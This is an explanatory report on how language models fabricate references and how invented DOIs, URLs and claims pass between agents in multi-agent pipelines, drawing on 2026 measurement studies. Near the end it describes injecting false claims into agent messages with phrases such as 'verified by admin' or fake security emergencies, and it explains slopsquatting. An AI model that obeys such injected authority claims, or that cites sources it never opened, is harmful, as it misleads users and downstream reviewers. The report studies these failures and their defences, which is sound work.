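# How Fabricated References Spread Between AI Agents, and How They Can Be Checked

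## What a fabricated reference is and how one agent passes it to another

A fabricated reference points to something that does not exist, such as a scientific paper nobody wrote or a software package nobody released. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce these references because they build text piece by piece from what is likely to come next, and a citation can look plausible without matching a real paper. Researchers mostly call these hallucinated references. A person who gets one from a chatbot can look it up, find nothing and discard it. But one model's output now often goes into another model with no person in between, and the invented paper may then turn up in the second model's work too.

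Models that work in this way are usually agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps and can call tools, such as a web search or a program that installs software. Developers often connect several agents so that one works on what another has produced. Agents connected in a fixed order form a pipeline. The point where one agent's output becomes another's input is a hand-off, and agents earlier in the order are upstream of the later, downstream ones. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical design for research questions. An orchestrator splits the question into tasks, reader agents fetch documents and extract snippets, an aggregator condenses the snippets into short reports, and a writer turns those into a long report with citations. The writer is at least two hand-offs away from the documents it cites.

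In this report, a reference is anything in an output that points to an outside object. Its identifier is the part a machine can look up, which may be a web address (URL), a package name, or a DOI. Resolving an identifier means looking it up and getting back the object or its record. A DOI is a string beginning with "10." that publishers register for an article, and its record normally gives the article's title, authors, journal and year.

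### Four faults and the checks that reveal them

References go wrong in several unrelated ways, and a check that catches one fault will often miss the others.

The object may not exist. Looking up the identifier is a way to check, but a failed lookup isn't conclusive, because real web pages disappear too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) call a URL non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They then search for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, they call the URL stale, meaning that it used to work. If the archive has no copy, they count the URL as hallucinated. They counted 3–13% of URLs as hallucinated, depending on the model. Some real pages were never archived, so a missing copy is good evidence that a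 URL was invented, but not proof.

A corrupted reference describes a real object wrongly, for example with invented authors or another article's DOI. Looking up the DOI alone can mislead. A real paper cited with an invented DOI fails the lookup, while a DOI that belongs to another work resolves although the citation is wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, classes both cases as identifier fabrication. So a checker has to compare the returned record with the title, authors and year in the citation, and search for the title if the lookup returns nothing. The DOI is also the field that models get right least often when they cite real works, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which summarises earlier measurements. They get the title right most often.

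Researchers differ in how they distinguish fabricated references from corrupted ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains "verifiably fabricated bibliographic information". That rule excludes a reference that only lacks its venue, but it can include one with a real title and false authors. Comparing the counts in two papers therefore requires knowing what each paper counted.

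A reference can also be correct in every detail even though the agent that supplied it never opened the source. Looking up the reference won't reveal this. Detecting it takes a record of the agent's tool calls, such as the signed receipts described in later sections. The problem is common. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that two models with web search wrote for one benchmark. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458. The models did have snippets of text from the search results (a median of 585 characters in Luna's case), but a snippet can easily leave out caveats that appear further down the page.

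Agents can easily commit this fault when they read summaries that contain citations. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) traces a case in a self-built personal agent called Alicia. For the claim that courage requires feeling fear and not suppressing it, Alicia cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. The note existed, but Alicia had not retrieved it. Alicia had retrieved one of its own earlier summaries, which cited the note, and had copied that citation without citing the summary. The note contained only the book's bibliographic details and one broad remark, with nothing about the claim. One person's system can't show how often this happens, but any agent that reads a summary with citations in it can do the same.

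In the remaining fault, the agent opened a real source, but the source does not support the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such errors into nine categories. They range from a changed number (the source reports side effects in 30% of participants, the citation gives 50%) to a finding about Twitter that the citation applies to all social media. To catch these errors, a person or a model has to compare the claim with the source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran three checks of increasing difficulty on the same citations: whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the stated facts. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. None of these checks can show whether the agent opened the page, since an agent can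 cite a page that supports its claim without having read it.

### An invented DOI in a pipeline of four agents

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether text-message reminders are worth paying for, and assigns four agents to the question. The search agent reports that reminders cut missed appointments by 31%, and cites a 2021 trial with the DOI 10.5555/hsr.2021.0482. Both the trial and the DOI are made up. An analyst agent uses the report to calculate that a clinic with 2,000 missed appointments a year would avoid 620 of them. A writer agent turns this into a page of advice, and a reviewer agent reads it for mistakes and approves it. At each hand-off, the DOI may stay the same, change or disappear, regardless of what happens to the 31% figure.

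If each agent copies the DOI exactly, the reviewer receives the same string the search agent made up. Anyone can still catch the error by looking up the DOI, because the lookup will fail at every stage. If nobody looks it up, the claim arrives with what appears to be a complete citation.

Agents in working systems do pass on false claims with references attached. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced sentences backwards through three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a search component stated that a US Space Force office would feed tracking data into shared databases, a claim found in none of the retrieved pages. The next agent repeated the claim and attached the URLs of real articles, and the orchestrator included both in the final report. Hirsch and colleagues filtered out invented URLs before tracing, so they show false claims being passed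 on with real references but don't measure how invented references spread.

The analyst might instead write 0428 for 0482, because a model generates the string afresh rather than copying it. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that models can break a number into several fragments, which makes small slips easy, and recommends leaving exact strings to ordinary software. That work is about data copied into program code, so its error rates may not apply to DOIs. A slip in an invented DOI hardly matters unless the new string happens to belong to a real article, in which case the lookup succeeds. Slips matter more when working out which agent is at fault. If the DOI in a final report does not resolve, the search agent may have invented it, or the writer may have garbled a good one, and only the text passed at each hand-off can show which happened.

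An agent can also replace one kind of identifier with another. In MS-Agent, another system Hirsch and colleagues examined, agents give their research notes short internal codes and keep the source URLs inside the notes. The last agent is supposed to replace the codes with the URLs, but it sometimes left a code in the final report, where it means nothing to a reader.

The third possibility is that the DOI disappears and the claim stays. The clinic's page then reads "Reminders would prevent about 620 missed appointments a year", with no citation. Hirsch and colleagues use the term "uncited output" for a sentence that agrees with the cited material the agent received but carries no citation. A reference lookup needs an identifier or a title, and this sentence has neither. A program that tests each entry in the reference list will report no failures, so by that measure the page looks better than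 one that kept the invented DOI.

Someone could still check the claim itself by searching for a trial that supports it. But the page no longer gives a year or a journal, so finding nothing would prove little, and the figure of 620 never appeared in any source, real or invented. A genuine reference two sentences later may also seem to cover the 620, because many people read a citation at the end of a passage as applying to all the uncited sentences before it. The program that Onweller and colleagues use to extract citations assigns them the same way.

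### Why the next agent accepts the reference

This can happen without an unusually careless agent downstream, because the analyst often has nothing to check the citation against. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe pipelines with much the same roles as the clinic's, in which each agent receives only the text its predecessor wrote, with no source documents or record of where a figure came from. The reviewer in their experiments can check only whether the text is internally consistent. The clinic's page would pass that test, because 31% of 2,000 is 620. Singh and Pawar planted altered numbers in financial analyses and did not test references, but a reviewer with no lookup tool is no better able to judge a DOI.

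Developers build systems this way because papers are long and a model can take in only so much text at once. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, one agent reads full papers and all the others work from bibliographic data and that agent's summaries.

The downstream agent's job is also normally to build on its input. The test that Hirsch and colleagues devised reflects this by judging each agent only against what that agent received, so an agent that accurately repeats a claim invented upstream passes. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but a pipeline can still deliver an invented claim when every agent after the first did what its developers wanted.

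Sometimes an upstream model judges the sourcing correctly, but that judgment is lost in the hand-off. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of web pages about fictional facts. Every page in a set ultimately depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. When asked directly about the sourcing, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 cases correctly. When it had to answer using only its own written summary of the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. That number fell to 3 when its own label for the sourcing was attached to the summary.

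The label works because the answering model follows it, but the model also follows labels that are wrong. When Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model that mislabelled some cases as well sourced, the answering models called the claim established in 159 of 164 such answers. These cases involved weakly sourced claims, not invented references. Still, a "DOI not looked up" note would probably help somewhat in the clinic's pipeline, and a "verified" note from an agent that had verified nothing would probably do real harm.

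### When a machine acts on the name

A false citation does harm only if a reader believes the claim, but a false package name can do harm without a reader. Programmers install packages by name from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and a coding agent can run the install command itself. If nobody has registered the invented name, the command fails and does little harm. If somebody has, the computer downloads whatever that person uploaded and may run it during installation. Slopsquatting means registering names that models tend to invent, in the hope that someone will install them.

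A successful lookup is better evidence for a paper than for a software package. Hardly anyone will publish a trial to match an invented DOI, so a DOI whose record fits the citation is good evidence that the paper exists. But a package name may resolve because someone registered it after models kept inventing it.

Invented commands lie somewhere in between. In another chain that Hirsch and colleagues traced, an agent made up a scheduling procedure for a Google cloud service and cited the official documentation, which didn't contain the command options it gave. Anyone who tried those options would most likely have got an error message. The orchestrator then reduced the procedure to a vague recommendation but kept the citation, so the final report no longer contained any commands a reader could test.

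If an invented package name is lost when one agent hands work to another, it does no harm, because the installer has nothing to fetch. A slopsquatting attack works only if the invented name reaches the installer letter for letter, whereas with a DOI, exact copying gives a checker the best chance of catching the fabrication.

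## How often models and research agents invent references

Whether an agent passes invented references to the next one depends mainly on whether it searched for sources or wrote them from memory. In tests published in 2026, models writing from memory invented from a tenth to nearly all of their references. Chatbots with search now seem to invent well under 1% of the web addresses they cite, although a Google research agent from 2025 probably invented about one in ten.

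### Why a model writes a reference that does not exist

A model writes a reference piece by piece, like any other text, and looks nothing up unless it calls a search tool. After a surname common in some field, it is likely to write a title containing that field's usual words, and then a journal that publishes such work.

Models rarely make grammatical mistakes because grammar follows rules they can learn, but no rule predicts who wrote a paper or when. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls such facts arbitrary, and proves that a model which predicts text well should get some of them wrong even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) ties the minimum error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the facts of some kind appear only once, a model trained purely to predict text should get at least about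 a fifth of all facts of that kind wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The theorems in both papers describe idealised models and don't give the rate for any product, since developers can also train a model to search or to admit that it doesn't know.

Models do worst on obscure papers, as the theory implies. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more accurate on works with more citations. Above about 1,000 citations, the model recalled a work's details almost word for word.

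There is also some direct evidence that models blend parts of real references. In one test in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave no valid references on artificial intelligence, and most of the references it invented were made from pieces of the example papers in the prompt. In an older study of ChatGPT that Rao and colleagues summarise, the invented references always combined a real journal with a nonexistent article. Xu and colleagues also found that when they repeated a prompt, real titles recurred much more often than invented ones, which suggests that the model composes an invented title afresh each time.

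Models may also recall the parts of a reference separately. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for computer science references and checked each part. When asked for 15 references at once, the models got 11–40% of titles right but only 3–13% of author lists. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier trained to detect errors in one part, such as the title, worked well on that part but was close to chance on the others. This fits with blending, though it can't show which real papers went into a particular false reference.

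Rao and colleagues suggest that research agents invent web addresses by blending patterns from the addresses of pages they have retrieved. This is still a conjecture, because the researchers could not see inside the commercial systems.

### References written from memory

GhostCite is the largest of these tests. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and got about 332,000 usable ones. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and counted the reference as invalid if it found no close match. It counted 14% of the references from DeepSeek V3.1 as invalid, 51% of those from GPT-5 and 95% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The researchers checked 400 of the references counted as invalid by hand and confirmed that 392 were. A real title with invented authors passes this test, so including corrupted references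 would raise the rates.

The prompt probably raised the rates. It required an exact number of references and prohibited apologies, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers would have had to invent four more to comply. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, presumably because the models' training data contained few or no papers from the last few years.

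Xu and colleagues switched on online search and step-by-step reasoning for some of the requests, so not all of these references were necessarily written from memory. The average invalid rate was 55% with both switched on, against 53% with both off, and GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%. But the researchers used a reseller's search setting and warn that it may not match the vendors' own search, so I would not conclude that search is useless.

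Other tests give quite different rates for similar models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini invented 11% of its references, the lowest rate of ten models, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 57%. GhostCite's rate for the larger GPT-5 was 51%. GPT-5-mini is unlikely to recall the literature so much better than GPT-5, so the gap probably comes mostly from the task. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer references than most of the other models, and may have left out the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

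Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found an invented reference in 55% of responses, and rates for individual models ranged from 10% to 98%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of its answers contained an invented reference. A refusal is much better for a downstream agent than an invented paper, but only two of the 26 models ever refused.

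The figures from 2023 are mainly of historical interest. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) put the share of nonexistent titles at 47% for GPT-4 and 60% for ChatGPT. A study by Walters and Wilder that same year found 18% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's results differed so much between the two tests that comparing these numbers with those from 2026 can't show how much models have improved.

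### Web addresses from systems that search

Rao and colleagues examined systems that do search. They extracted the URLs from existing answers that ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems had given to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They classed a failed URL as stale if the Wayback Machine had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. They did not count error 403 as a failure, because it usually means the site is blocking automated visitors.

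| System | URLs | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
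| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report a total of 53,090 URLs, but the counts for these ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems with answers in DRBench.

Two of the ten are deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. Across both agents, 10.7% of URLs were hallucinated, against 4.8% for the eight models that do a simpler search. The higher rate comes from Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the two agents' URLs. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, less than the average for the simpler systems. One research agent therefore had a serious problem, but the data don't show that research agents in general invent more URLs.

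Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many steps, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. Onweller and colleagues later found some evidence against the idea that the number of steps matters. They varied the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and more than 92% of the links worked at every setting. Restricting what an agent can cite seems more promising. The agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is told not to construct URLs, and to cite the ID of a snippet that a search returned instead. The model could still make up an ID, but ordinary software would detect that no snippet has that ID.

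Rao and colleagues compared fields using ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced 168,021 URLs, of which 8.2% did not resolve. This rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied the most between fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Invented URLs probably explain little of these differences. Rao and colleagues took the ExpertQA URLs from the fields where each provider lists its search results, not from the text the model wrote. Most of the failures are therefore likely to be pages that had disappeared or sites that blocked the checking program.

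### Errors in the archive check

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds. Their method doesn't guarantee that, because it can err in both directions.

Some measurement errors make the rate too low. If a publisher's site blocks programs, an invented address on it returns error 403 and is not counted. The researchers opened 383 addresses with this error in a real browser and report that 99.7% were not dead. But in 84% of cases the browser reached only a paywall or another block, which shows that the site works but not that the page exists. Some sites return an ordinary page for any address, including an invented one, and the archive may have saved a copy of such a page.

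Other errors make the rate too high. A real page that is missing from the archive looks invented once it goes offline, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Their main count also treats a URL as failed if the server returns a "too many requests" error or the connection drops. In the browser check, 99% of the URLs with that error and about half of those with dropped connections belonged to working sites.

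Newer data give an idea of how often real pages look invented. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected chats from 613 users of four chatbots and applied nearly the same test to the cited URLs, separating those the search tool had returned from those the model had added. A model can't have invented a URL that its search tool returned. Yet among 159,580 such URLs in ChatGPT's answers, the test labelled 3,190 hallucinated and 2,566 dead but archived, so more than half of the missing pages had no archived copy. Amani and colleagues count these 3,190 URLs as hallucinations, but gaps in the archive or mistakes in the search index are more likely explanations.

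Gaps of that size could account for all of the 3.5% for OpenAI's research agent, given that another 6.6% of its URLs were stale. They can't account for all of Google's 13.3%, because only 5.2% of Google's URLs were stale. If the ratio of unarchived real pages to stale ones was the same as ChatGPT's, about 6.5% of Google's URLs were real pages missing from the archive and about 7% were invented. If the ratio was the same as for OpenAI's agent, and that agent invented nothing, about 10% of Google's URLs were invented. Both estimates are rough, because the archive covers some sites much better than others.

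The four OpenAI models with no stale URLs probably invented most of their failed URLs. They had about 110 failures between them, and if many of those had once been real pages, the archive should have had copies of at least a few.

### Systems from 2026

The systems in Rao and colleagues' table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better. Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 prompts to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. The models cited 11,730 URLs. All but 50 came from their search results, and only one of those 50 was labelled hallucinated.

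The donated chats, some from 2023, show a similar pattern. In them, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok cited about 176,000 URLs, including about 9,200 that were not in the search results. The test labelled 95 of those 9,200 as hallucinated and could not classify another 877. Even if all 972 were invented, they would make up only about 0.6% of the cited URLs.

Chat answers are short, however, and usually cite fewer than ten pages. For longer reports by research agents, Onweller and colleagues found that every link from GPT-5.4 worked, as did 97% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted blocked pages as failures and did not check dead links against an archive, so probably fewer than 3% of Claude's links and 6% of Gemini's were invented. Weaker models did worse, and only 81% of the links from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick worked.

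A model that gives real URLs may still invent scholarly references, since it can copy an address from a search result and write the authors and title from memory. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of the chatbot on orthopaedic guidelines. The chatbot invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7%, and got fewer than half completely right. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, returned some invented references.

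Some higher figures for models with search include more than invented references. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, but that includes claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them.

### What the next agent receives

Google's research agent cited 113 URLs per report on average. If 13.3% of those were invented, a downstream agent would receive about 15 of them with each report, or 8 to 11 if the true rate is 7–10%. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per report. At a rate of 3.5%, between one and two of those would be invented, or possibly none if gaps in the archive explain the whole rate.

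A downstream agent may use only some of these URLs. If it picks ten at random, and each is invented or real independently of the others, Rao and colleagues' rates imply a 76% chance that at least one is invented when the URLs come from Google's agent, and a 30% chance when they come from OpenAI's.

Independence is a doubtful assumption because errors may cluster. An average of 1.4 per report could mean that most reports contain one or two, or that one report in ten contains fourteen and the rest contain none. Rao and colleagues give only averages, but clusters appear in tests of scholarly references. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* describes ten cardiology references that ChatGPT-5 invented. Nine were on a single broad, emerging topic, for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. All ten came after the eleventh item in a list, and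 lists of up to ten items contained no invented references.

Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, so length may matter less once a list is already long. Still, an agent or person who checks only the first few entries could easily conclude that a list is sound and miss invented references further down.

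## What happens to an error as it passes through several agents

A false claim that enters a pipeline early often reaches the end unless something checks it. In the most detailed experiment so far, three in five planted errors remained in the final report when nothing checked them. In another experiment, errors became rarer as more agents revised a text, but the questions covered general knowledge that the later agents already had. Nearly all of this research is about false claims rather than references, so applying it to an invented DOI takes some guesswork.

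### Altered numbers in a pipeline of four agents

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline that answers questions about company finances. A Researcher agent extracts figures from a company's filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a 300–500 word report, and a Reviewer looks for inconsistencies. Only the Researcher sees the filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three of the extracted figures per question (346 across 140 questions), changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In one example, the program changed a cost of $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst then calculated that costs had risen by 8.3%, the Writer attributed the increase to supply chains, and the Reviewer approved the report.

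Singh and Pawar first measured how easy the altered numbers were to spot at each stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of them in the Researcher's output, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. A simple program given the true figures found 91.9% at the first stage and 67.1% at the last. In the final report, 82 of the 346 altered numbers were missed by both checkers.

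Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to recognise as agents turn figures into prose. That is probably true to some extent, but no checker can flag a number the Writer has left out. In a later run without checks, the share of altered numbers still in the text fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 60.7% in the final report. That run used a different model, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, omissions on that scale could explain most of the decline for both checkers, and some of the 82 "undetected" errors may be numbers that no reader would have seen. An omitted number can still do harm if another figure depends on it, as the clinic's 620 appointments depend on the invented 31%.

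Better models detect more errors, up to a point. On the Researcher's output, detection ranged from 51.4% for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is 13% too high is still believable for a large company.

### A check at the end and a check at every hand-off

Singh and Pawar then compared three arrangements of the pipeline, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. The share of altered numbers that survived into the final report was 60.7% with no check, 58.4% with a check after the Reviewer, and 16.2% with a check, which they call a gate, at every hand-off. With gates at every hand-off, the share of reports free of altered numbers rose from 18.6% to 68.6%.

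They take this to mean that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment can't show that, because the final check only flagged errors. It could not change the report, so the small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be chance. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back for correction. Such a check would have had many errors to correct, since the program in the earlier experiment still found two-thirds of the altered numbers in the final text.

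The gates also had access to the correct figures, which few real systems have. Each gate compared the numbers in a message with the correct ones and identified which ones the next agent should replace. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm, but in 87 of them the next agent removed the incorrect figure without adding the correct one.

Singh and Pawar report that the gates reduced quality, based on a model's ratings of the reports for consistency. Reports with gates scored 3.93 out of 5, those with only a final check scored 4.44, and those with no check scored 4.16. Since the final check changed nothing, the gap of 0.28 between 4.16 and 4.44 is presumably noise too. The gap between 3.93 and 4.16 is smaller, so it is unclear whether the gates made the reports worse.

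### Why the escape rates do not multiply

For pipelines of other lengths, Singh and Pawar propose a formula. If s₁ is the share of errors that escapes the first gate, s₂ the share that escapes the second, and so on, then the share that survives a pipeline of n agents is

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

Their gates let through 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, so the formula gives a survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. The measured rate was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted.

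A bigger problem is that multiplying the rates is only valid if each one describes the errors that got past the gates before it, and Singh and Pawar calculated all three as shares of the original 346. They also report that at least one gate caught 76.9% of them, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice what the formula gives. The first gate alone missed 24.6%, so about 94% of the errors that got past it also got past the other two. This isn't surprising, because all three gates were the same program, and if it could not match a number in one format, it would probably fail again at the next hand-off.

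The formula also ignores omissions. Without gates, every escape rate is 100%, so the formula predicts 100% survival, but measured survival was 60.7%. Survival fell at every stage in Singh and Pawar's data, so adding agents to a pipeline without gates would more likely lower it, although they expect the opposite.

The table shows how many of the 346 altered numbers were present at each stage and how many the gates flagged. The last column is the count flagged divided by the count present, which assumes that a gate can only flag what is still in the text.

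| Output of | Present, no checks | Present, with gates | Gate flagged | Flagged as share of present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | no gate | |

Most of the 89.3% of errors that escaped the last gate were no longer in the text, though Singh and Pawar interpret them as errors that prose had made almost impossible to recover. The last gate caught 43% of the errors that were still in the text, which is worse than the 78% and 74% at the earlier gates but far better than the 10.7% it caught overall.

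The table also casts some doubt on Singh and Pawar's advice to prioritize the first gate. That gate flagged 75.4% of the numbers, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's output, so at least 45% were flagged but remained. Perhaps the Analyst repeated them next to the correction. The large drop came one stage later, after the second gate had flagged many of them again. Singh and Pawar never ran the pipeline with only the first gate, so we don't know how much it would achieve alone.

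### A chain in which errors became rarer

Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got a seemingly opposite result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In the main experiment, they planted no errors and let each agent improve on the answers before it. In the chains of three, a hallucination score from 0 to 1 fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

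Answers can contain fewer hallucinations and also be less accurate, probably because of how the score works. It combines a language model's judgment with a comparison between each claim and a list of reference facts. A true claim can score badly if nothing on the list resembles it, while a vague claim can score well if it sounds like something on the list, so an agent can improve the score by cutting detail. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as preserved errors and 7% as errors that got worse. Agents deleted another 11%, and in about 4% of cases they spoiled or removed a correct claim.

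Some of the fall also comes from the change of model. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, as the averages for each model show. In a separate test, the researchers tried all six orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. So reading other agents' drafts seems to have helped, but accounts for only a little over half of the fall.

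This is compatible with what Singh and Pawar found. Their Analyst had no way to check a company's costs because it was not given the filing. The later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, and most models can explain how photosynthesis works, so these agents could recognise a mistake and correct it from their training. Planted errors also became rarer in Singh and Pawar's system, where the Writer left out nearly three in ten of the altered numbers it received.

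An invented DOI is much more like the altered cost figure. Models are bad at recalling DOIs, so a later agent usually won't detect that one is wrong. Giving that agent the original question probably won't help on its own, but it might if the agent also uses a search tool.

### Repetition taken for confirmation

An agent in a pipeline normally receives a claim once, but in a group that exchanges messages over several rounds, it may receive the same claim from several others and take their agreement as evidence. Suppose each agent gets some fact wrong one time in ten. If three agents answer separately, all three will be wrong about once in a thousand cases, and they will seldom make the same mistake. If two of them copy the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten. A fourth agent that sees only three matching answers can't tell whether they were produced separately or copied.

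Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with a model from the study of epidemics. For each agent, s is the probability that it currently relies on the claim, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the probabilities for the agents whose messages it reads. In the next round, its probability is

(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

δ is the chance that an agent drops a claim it has adopted, and β is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim passes it on. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one neighbour passes the claim on. If β is 0.37, the value that fitted a group in which everyone reads everyone else, one neighbour with the claim has a 37% chance of passing it on. Two neighbours have a combined chance of 60%, and four have 84%. The chance is the same whether the four found the claim separately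 or all copied it from one message.

The model fits the researchers' measurements well. For the main fit, they had groups of five agents pass on a random codeword, which is neither true nor false. An agent with more neighbours has more chances to copy the codeword, so the good fit isn't evidence that agents find repetition convincing.

They also derive a rule that a claim should grow from a small start if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is a number that depends on who reads whom. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone else and 2 if all communication goes through one central agent. In a pipeline, where messages only move forward, ρ is zero, so the rule predicts that no claim will grow. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a pipeline on average. The full equation handles pipelines well enough, but the rule is only useful for groups in which messages can circulate.

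### Who starts the claim, and how it is worded

In their main experiment on ordinary systems, Xie and colleagues planted a false notice about a change of data source in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. It spread to every agent in five of them and to 89% of agents in LangChain. Reviewers in some of the groups did not stop it. But the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to obey, so the result reflects the tendency to follow instructions as well as the readiness to believe false claims.

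In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a central agent, a claim planted in that agent infected the whole group. When the claim was planted in another agent, the infection rate was only 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI, because the claim had to get past the central agent before any other agent could read it. The orchestrator in a research system has the same central position.

The researchers also tried to insert false claims through ordinary messages. A plainly stated claim rarely affected the final product, although in one setting it did so in 47% of tasks. Adding a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin" raised the success rate to 85–100% in five of the frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. Presenting the claim as part of a fake security emergency worked about as well. The experiment didn't include citations, but I suspect they would have a similar, if weaker,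 effect, because a citation also suggests that someone has established the claim.

Xie and colleagues defend against this by putting a program between the agents. It splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the evidence. The program has three settings for the remaining claims. The most lenient passes them on with a warning, the middle one verifies those from central agents, and the strictest verifies them all. On average, these settings kept the false claim out of the final product in 89%, 93% and 94% of attacks, respectively. Asking agents to review their own messages kept it out in 32%. The researchers built the knowledge base for verification themselves, and an outside source might not cover the relevant claims as well.

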